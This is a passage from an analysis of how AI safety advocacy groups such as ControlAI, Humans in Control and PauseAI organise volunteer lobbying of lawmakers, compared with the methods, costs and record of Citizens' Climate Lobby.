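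The Canadian operation has only a few staff, but Samuel Buteau, the AI researcher who leads it, briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone, according to ControlAI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the organization's totals for other countries.

| Country | Briefings | Lawmakers who support the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 | Not given |
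| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months | More than 30 |
| United Kingdom | Not given separately | More than 125 |
| All four countries, including Germany | More than 400 lawmakers since November 2024 | Not given |

The American figure includes staff, while the Canadian one counts only legislators, so they are not comparable. An expert who has worked with leading AI researchers can answer technical questions that most volunteers could not. But Buteau cannot be a constituent of all 34 lawmakers, and legislators will learn little from him about whether voters care.

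The messages could help here. If all 195,000 had gone to Congress, each of its 535 voting members would have received about 365. If each sender had written to one representative and two senators, 65,000 people could have sent them all. Some messages may have gone to state officials, so the number per congressional office is probably lower. ControlAI says on its home page that British lawmakers joined its campaign "in part" because they had received thousands of messages from the public. It offers no similar evidence for the United States.

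*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an independent assessment, also concerns outreach by staff. It compares how fast ControlAI recruited parliamentarians with the record of eight other British campaigns, including Results UK (the British counterpart of RESULTS) and the climate campaigns Zero Hour and The Big Ask. It concludes that more money for the outreach would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Recruitment is a useful early measure, but signing up takes little commitment. The Climate Solutions Caucus also grew quickly, yet most of its Republicans voted for the anti-carbon-tax resolution.

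### Humans in Control

Humans in Control plans to pressure presidential candidates. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director on 10 August. Humans in Control (2026) wants AI to assist humans without taking their place, wants both developers and public authorities to answer for any damage it does, and opposes building systems that would escape human control. The group calls itself cross-partisan. Its long-term aim is an international agreement barring any company or country from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled.

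Its nearer-term goal is for the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take executive action on AI safeguards early in 2029. It is therefore organising in states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries, where candidates spend a lot of time and volunteers have a good chance of questioning them in person. It expects candidates to be most open while they are still working out their positions. Focusing on the president suits a group that wants a treaty, since the president negotiates treaties and directs the federal agencies. However, it gives volunteers less reason to get to know their House member's staff.

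Humans in Control uses the "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. An organiser who trained six leaders, each with a team of six, would support 42 volunteers while working directly with only six. The model depends on volunteers who will take responsibility for others, who are harder to find than people who will attend one event.

Humans in Control's job advertisement *Distributed Organizing Manager* describes a process in which staff contact each person who signs up, explain the issue, and lead them to a first action, a second, and then more responsibility. Another advertisement, *State Organizer*, offers $60,000 to $90,000 a year to someone who will build the organisation in New Hampshire, whereas Citizens' Climate Lobby's state coordinators are volunteers.

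For now, the volunteers mostly recruit and teach. Their main event is a presentation called *AI Reality Check*, which Humans in Control's New Hampshire listing describes as short, free and in plain language, with practical ways to take action. The group planned a national day of these presentations for 14 November 2026, including one at a public library in Issaquah, Washington. Issaquah is far from the early-primary states, so the programme also serves people who live where the group has no paid organiser.

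The presentations combine present problems, such as job losses, scams and harm to children, with the possibility that people will lose control of future systems. Humans in Control recognises the risk that people may join because of the present problems and not want to campaign on loss of control. It hopes that training and clear core messages will keep volunteers focused. ControlAI avoids this by campaigning only on extinction, but it loses people who care mainly about data centres or their children's safety. Humans in Control will probably recruit more widely than ControlAI, but its volunteers will probably agree less about what to ask for.

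Humans in Control also acknowledges that in-person organising may grow too slowly to affect the 2028 election, that the group may fail to win trust in both parties, and that public pressure cannot produce an international agreement without policy experts and diplomats. It had formed volunteer teams and given presentations in several states by the time Warnow took over, but considers it too early to judge the results. It wants to know whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff, which is a better test of a local organisation than the number of meetings or messages.

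Like CCL, Humans in Control has a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). It uses the 501(c)(4) to work with candidates, whereas CCL stays out of election campaigns. Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but not from the companies' founders or top executives.

The clearest link with the climate movement is Warnow, who co-founded the international climate campaign 350.org, helped to organise the People's Climate March and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. 350.org became known for marches and days of action, so his experience comes from a different branch of the movement than CCL's. The day of presentations in November was similar to those days of action in that local groups acted on the same date.

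Humans in Control planned to use the snowflake model before Warnow led the group. Gates was still executive director when it advertised, in *Grassroots Engagement Director*, for someone to build a pipeline of volunteer leaders on that model and a series of steps leading up to running a chapter. Barack Obama's presidential campaigns had made the model well known, so the group is as likely to have taken it from election campaigning as from climate work.

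Humans in Control describes no role like CCL's liaison. It aims to build lasting relationships among volunteers, their leaders and the organisation. A volunteer who questions a candidate in New Hampshire may never meet that candidate again. Even if they did build a relationship, it would lose much of its value if the candidate dropped out, whereas a CCL liaison can expect a House member to stay for at least two years.

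### A proposal based on RESULTS Australia

One advocate has suggested copying RESULTS, the organisation from which CCL came. In an online exchange, the advocate argued that the public wanted regulation of frontier AI but no grassroots group was directing that feeling at politicians. The advocate proposed a group modelled on RESULTS Australia, which works almost entirely by having concerned citizens speak with politicians about global health and poverty. The advocate thought PauseAI concentrated on protests and the media, and tentatively favoured leaving lobbying to a separate organisation so that each could specialise and protect its reputation.

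Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, replied that protests were the most visible part of its work but only a small portion of it. He believed that most of its results had come from volunteers' private lobbying. He had spent far more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. He had also built a tool to help volunteers email their representatives, and had run workshops on using it. He defended combining protest with lobbying, as Greenpeace has done for decades. He thought protests attract recruits who then become lobbyists, and give an organisation a name that politicians recognise.

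The disagreement is partly about reputation. A politician who recognises PauseAI from a protest may be more or less willing to meet its volunteers, depending on what the politician thought of the protest. RESULTS and CCL avoid the question by keeping to lobbying and press work. Meindertsma offered his own experience as evidence, but he did not compare offices that had seen a protest with offices that had not.

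PauseAI's volunteers now do some of what the advocate wanted. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* includes an account by a member of a small PauseAI chapter, probably in Australia, since its members have MPs and live in different states. Members share sample emails and compare the replies, and an experienced volunteer can join a member's first meeting or talk it over afterwards. If a member doesn't feel up to meeting an MP, another volunteer will go instead, whatever state the member lives in. This support makes lobbying less frightening, but a substitute may have no vote in the MP's district. CCL required every team at its spring lobby day to include a constituent. The chapter was still working out how to track the effects of its work.

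### Possible debts to CCL

Blair, ControlAI and Humans in Control do not credit CCL when they describe their methods. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that some AI safety groups have begun to use strategies more like those of other causes, including climate advocacy, but this similarity in tactics does not establish that anyone copied CCL.

Similar advice circulates among AI groups. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers who meet legislators about AI, recommends accepting a cup of coffee because "you're building a relationship, not delivering a pitch". It also describes staffers as candid listeners on whom volunteers can try new arguments. CCL's volunteers would recognise both pieces of advice, but the resources the guide recommends are ControlAI's lessons from briefing more than 140 lawmakers and Democracy in Practice, a training programme for citizens who want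 to meet legislators about the risks of AI.

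## Which parts of the model suit AI policy

Any group can book meetings, rehearse volunteers and thank staffers afterwards, which is probably why AI groups that aren't known to have copied Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) do much the same things. CCL also had years to work, one policy that all its volunteers could learn, and a subject on which some legislators in both parties would listen. AI groups have only some of these advantages.

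### Lobby days and liaisons

A lobby day needs constituents from many districts, offices that agree to see them, and staff to book the meetings. CCL took about five years to build this, growing from 3 volunteers in 2009 to more than 600 in 2014. Further growth didn't bring more meetings. Green Energy Times' *Lobbying Congress for Bipartisan Climate Action* (2024) reports 442 meetings by 1,000 volunteers, compared with 507 by about 600 volunteers a decade earlier. An AI group would therefore gain most from its first few hundred lobbyists. PauseAI US arranged meetings for at least 60 people in April 2026, which is close to CCL's 82 volunteers in 2011. If it grew as fast as CCL did, it could match CCL's 2014 turnout in 2029.

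Video meetings could make this quicker, since CCL's online round in November 2025 involved more than 300 teams and no travel. Finding something new to ask for at each meeting is harder. CCL can go back three times a year because Congress nearly always has an energy, forest or budget bill in progress. PauseAI US mainly asks for a treaty, which House members cannot vote on, so a second visit may add little to the first.

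The liaison's job depends on a volunteer who lives in the district, stays for years and keeps confidences, and none of that is specific to climate. A group can also start without CCL's online logs. The United Church of Christ's *Liaison Responsibilities and Tips* (2025) describes a climate network that gives its liaisons a shared spreadsheet of email addresses and tells them to contact both the scheduler and the climate aide. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the network's meetings are with staff. An AI liaison would have to follow a faster-moving subject, but Max Blair's experience in Pittsburgh suggests that a busy aide values someone who keeps up with it.

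### How many volunteers it would take

Suppose an AI group wanted a separate team of five volunteers, one of them a liaison, for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, and each team met with its member's office four times a year, in the district or by video. Assume that each liaison gives two hours a week, including meetings and training, which is the least that Blair spends on his coalition. The other four volunteers each spend four hours on every meeting, including rehearsal and follow-up, and an hour a month on a training call.

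| | Per office | All 535 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5 | 2,675 |
| Meetings a year | 4 | 2,140 |
| Liaison's hours | 104 | 55,640 |
| Other volunteers' hours on meetings | 64 | 34,240 |
| Other volunteers' hours in training | 48 | 25,680 |
| Total hours a year | 216 | 115,560 |

CCL itself held about 750 meetings across its national rounds of November 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, roughly a third of 2,140, although its chapters also meet offices at other times.

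No AI group has shown that it has anything like the 2,675 trained lobbyists the plan needs. PauseAI US has more than 50 local groups, which could cover 50 offices if each supplied five people. It reports groups in 25 states, so senators from the other 25 may have no group at home. Its 194 meetings to date are 9 per cent of what the plan requires in one year. ControlAI may have more potential volunteers. If the senders of its 195,000 messages each wrote to three legislators, there are 65,000 of them, and the plan would need one in 24. But each volunteer would have to give at least 28 hours a year, far more than the minutes it takes to send a message.

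CCL says its liaisons change frequently. If a quarter of the AI group's volunteers quit each year, it would have to train about 670 replacements, or 13 a week. It would also need 64 paid organisers if each could support 42 volunteers, as in the example of the snowflake model. At the $60,000 to $90,000 that Humans in Control offered in New Hampshire, their salaries would total between $3.8 million and $5.8 million a year. CCL and its sister charity, Citizens' Climate Education (CCE), spent $2.9 million on all their personnel in 2025. They can spend less because experienced volunteers run the chapters and coordinate the states, and a new group has few such people.

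A smaller plan covering 60 offices is within reach, and would need 300 volunteers and about 13,000 hours a year. The group could focus on members of the committees that handle AI bills, but only where it has constituents. Its keenest volunteers may live in districts whose legislators have little influence, as one participant in PauseAI US's conference found.

### Monthly training and what it costs

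CCL's national monthly call is easy to imitate, because anyone can run a meeting on Zoom. The main expense is the staff who prepare the material. Besides personnel, the 2025 accounts of CCL and CCE show about $403,000 for conferences and meetings and $227,000 for technology. CCL spent $2,194 on what it labels "lobbying". Nearly all the money spent on volunteer lobbying goes to finding, teaching and organising the volunteers.

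AI groups have far less money. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. CCL and CCE spend that much in less than two months. PauseAI, the international body that Fournes now leads, needed $300,000 a year to survive and said its money would run out in October 2026. Its most ambitious budget, about $3.5 million a year, was still less than CCL and CCE spent in 2025.

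PauseAI tries to save money by training organisers who then train others. About eighty people attended its conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian branch. The French branch has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff and started ten local groups in about six months. These are the best examples from a fundraiser, but they suggest that local groups can multiply without a large central staff. Keeping the groups informed is harder in AI than it was for CCL, which could teach the same carbon policy for years. PauseAI had to send its volunteers an urgent briefing when Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos.

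### One shared request

CCL's volunteers could learn one policy and keep asking for it because the carbon fee did not go out of date. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. AI groups want different policies. PauseAI US asks for a treaty to pause frontier AI, ControlAI asks for a ban on superintelligence, and others ask for testing and outside audits. A staffer who hears from two of these groups in a month can tell each that advocates haven't agreed on what they want.

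The requests are compatible, since a legislator could vote for testing now and support a treaty later. The groups could keep their own main requests and share a supporting one, such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which PauseAI US already raises. CCL's experience is a reason to choose the shared request carefully, because an office that supported the forests bill CCL backed moved no closer to supporting permitting reform. Test results, however, could give legislators evidence about whether a pause is necessary.

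Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that any request will last long enough to sustain a movement. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that people join movements for specific demands and feel betrayed when those demands change, but good AI policy has to change with the technology. He thinks a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already be unworkable. He adds that supporters have no visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners can use the number of road deaths to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

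Da Rui and Fournes answer that a movement needs one clear demand, and that they would give up the pause for a better means. CCL's history partly supports each side. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *2025 Policy Roadmap* (2025) divided the work into five "lanes": defending existing climate policy, carbon pricing, permitting, forests and clean energy. Volunteers could move between lanes, and staff advised everyone when to act. More than 750 people still came to Washington in July 2026, so most of the active lobbyists seem to have accepted the change.

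But CCL changed slowly. It was still promoting the carbon bill in 2023, long after Republicans had stopped signing on to it, and some volunteers remain attached to the bill. In March 2026 CCL surveyed volunteers about its past carbon pricing work, and that September more than 400 people attended the first session of a carbon pricing course. An AI group that had to replace its main request every year or two would strain its members' loyalty much more.

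### Courtesy and a shared name

Courtesy works for CCL because everyone who uses its name follows the same rules, and because a staffer can tell its volunteers from those of angrier climate groups. AI groups are harder to tell apart. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man arrested for the attack had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. A staffer who believes PauseAI had no part in it could still hesitate to meet anyone from a group with that name.

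Since new leaders took over in December 2025, PauseAI has tightened its control over its branches. According to da Rui and Fournes, members sign a code of conduct, the central body can withdraw a branch's right to use the PauseAI name, and PauseAI refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence. This control resembles CCL's and is probably worth copying, but PauseAI cannot impose it on PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

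### Work with both parties

CCL designed its carbon fee to appeal to both parties and gave conservative volunteers their own lobby day. Most Republicans still voted against a carbon tax because their leaders had made the issue a test of party loyalty.

Party positions on AI were less settled in late 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with channelling the public opposition that produced this vote. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. The December 2026 permitting law, which makes large data centres pay for the electricity infrastructure they need, passed with votes from both parties.

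AI policy also showed signs of a partisan split. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted new AI rules in September 2026, while the bill to ban superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat. Anger over data centres helped Democrats in the November elections, which gives each party a reason to treat AI as the other's issue. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group must avoid the polarisation of climate politics "at all costs".

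Recruiting conservative volunteers was probably worth more to CCL before Republican leaders had taken a position. Its separate lobby day for conservatives began in 2020, two years after the House vote on carbon taxes, and no new House Republican cosponsored the carbon bill after 2018. Trump and Johnson have started to take a position on AI, but Republicans such as Josh Hawley still sponsor safety bills, so an AI group has more to gain from conservative constituents now than it will if those Republicans stop.

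### Time, and the case for patience

CCL began in October 2007, and its carbon bill reached Congress eleven years later, in November 2018. An AI campaign that started in 2026 and took as long would reach that stage in 2037. Forecasts differ on whether general AI will have arrived by then. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. In a June 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. PauseAI plans for the shorter timeline and hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years.

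AI groups do not have to repeat all of CCL's wait, because Congress already has AI bills with sponsors. Those bills lack the votes to pass, as CCL's carbon bill did after eleven years of preparation.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that AI, like climate change, has many harms and no single cure, so advocates should be patient and first create the conditions for good policy. They should build organisations that know politicians, staffers and journalists, win small victories and gradually widen the range of acceptable ideas. They can begin before they have settled on a policy. The essay's main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, whose better provisions it credits to organisations that had spent years designing climate policy and earning politicians' trust.

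Parts of CCL's record support him. Its contacts in Congress outlasted the carbon bill, and it could use them for permitting reform. He also warned that "elegant" policies such as carbon pricing had proved hard to enact and that progress came from a patchwork of measures, and CCL came to work in roughly that way. But the Inflation Reduction Act is weak evidence for volunteer lobbying, since Democrats left out the policy that CCL's volunteers had spent years requesting. The organisations he credits could write legislation as well as maintain relationships.

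His argument also assumes that the really serious risks of AI are medium- and long-term. He accepts that AI will probably move faster than climate change and that a sudden loss of control might leave no time to recover. If the forecasts with shorter timelines are right, a group that builds trust before asking for much could ask too late.

A crisis can bring results sooner, but only for groups that are ready. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner describes how storms and floods brought shock, counter-arguments and then silence. The campaigner cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and a ready set of ideas at the same time. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI had a crisis and plenty of proposals but no broad movement. CCL's best recent result, the permitting law, fits this account fairly well. CCL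 had lobbied for permitting reform for years, so it was ready when rising electricity prices made the subject urgent. The law might have passed without CCL, but a group that began organising that autumn would have had almost no chance to contribute.

### Voters' costs and industry money

In one respect, AI groups have an easier request to make. The carbon fee failed largely because politicians feared blame for higher fuel prices, whereas rules on testing would fall on a few companies and would not raise petrol prices. *Second Thoughts* calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial beside the trillions needed to replace the world's energy systems, leaving aside the benefits lost by moving more slowly. A pause is harder to sell because AI companies promise great benefits, including medical ones, while nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, as the campaigner in *Notes from the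 other existential risk* points out.

Those few companies and their investors can spend heavily to stop rules they dislike. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that the network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By spring 2026 it claimed to have raised $140 million, though it had reported just over $75 million. The $140 million is 33 times what CCL and CCE spent in 2025.

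CCL responds to corporate lobbying by making sure Congress also hears from ordinary people. In its *2025 Year-End Fundraiser* (2025), Citizens' Climate Education calls itself "Earth's lobbying team". Volunteers can tell legislators what constituents think, but they cannot protect them from millions of dollars of hostile advertising. In CCL's terms, industry money makes it less politically safe to support AI rules, and political safety is the condition CCL finds hardest to provide.

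CCL has little experience of winning against a united industry. The American Petroleum Institute was on its side over the permitting law, and the Farm Bureau supported the bill on farmers' carbon credits. AI groups may need allies with votes and money of their own, such as unions, or an electoral arm like Humans in Control's. Many people who build AI agree that it is dangerous, which gives AI groups a kind of ally that early climate campaigners mostly lacked.

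### Leicht's objection to building a movement

Leicht thinks a popular movement could damage the support that AI safety already has. He argues that senators dropped the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety organisations recruit and fund the next wave of callers, opponents can dismiss the calls as "astroturf", meaning paid support disguised as spontaneous. He says senior officials in the Trump administration already discount advice they can trace to the field's main donors.

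Supporters of a movement told Leicht that votes count no matter who organised the voters. He replied that politicians care less about a few thousand activists than about what those activists reveal about the wider public, and that recruited activists reveal less. Da Rui and Fournes believe politicians do need organised constituents. At PauseAI's Brussels conference, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. The House member whom Blair lobbies has told his staff much the same thing.

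CCL has openly recruited, trained and scripted volunteers for nearly two decades, and lawmakers' offices still meet them. Two practices probably protect it from accusations of astroturfing: constituents attend the meetings, and most of its money comes from individuals. An AI group that relied on a few wealthy donors would have a weaker defense.

Leicht also expects people with other grievances to take over a movement. There is some evidence for this in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article by a founding director of PauseAI Australia, who estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. The chapter tries to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction. CCL has also controlled its message closely, but its aims still drifted as its staff looked for bills that could pass, and it ended up backing a permitting law that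 critics say will raise emissions. Central control can keep volunteers from changing a group's purpose, but its leaders can still change it.

He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. CCL's conservative lobby day is a modest precedent, since its volunteers speak to Republicans as fellow conservatives. Groups of nurses, teachers or musicians could lobby on AI in the same way, although they might care more about their own jobs than about frontier systems.

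The fear that a movement will polarise AI is harder to test. CCL's volunteers avoided partisan attacks and probably did not cause the partisan divide over climate policy, but they could not undo it. Leicht's warning therefore applies more to protests and public campaigns than to constituents who meet a staffer twice a year.

### The case for confrontation

Others in AI safety think the movement is too quiet. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety can never match the industry's power unless it joins forces with larger constituencies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to recruit people worried about their children or a nearby data centre, then introduce them to the risk of extinction. A poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. Erik Hoel, a scientist and writer,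 recommended in 2023 that AI activists copy the climate movement tactics he considered effective: "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

Climate campaigners disagree about this. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. The campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* thinks the movement relied too much on fear, which left people feeling helpless, and did better when it appealed to everyday concerns.

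CCL's courteous visits won meetings, caucus members and signatures on modest bills, but they rarely persuaded legislators to defy party leaders. Confrontation is meant to do what those visits rarely did, but CCL's record is not evidence that it would have worked better. Environmental groups campaigned against friendly Republicans with mixed results, and no protest was likely to change Joe Manchin's vote on a carbon price.

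Lobbyists and protesters may help each other if politicians can tell them apart. Leicht points to research on the "radical flank effect", in which moderates gain from vocal activists only when people see the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups can achieve that separation, because so many share donors and acquaintances. CCL keeps to lobbying and press work, under a name that no protest group uses. An AI group that wanted the same access would probably need its own name, its own donors and a rule against organising protests. It could still raise the public's wider worries in its meetings, talking about jobs in one office and national security in the next, as CCL does when it gives Republicans and Democrats different reasons for the same request.
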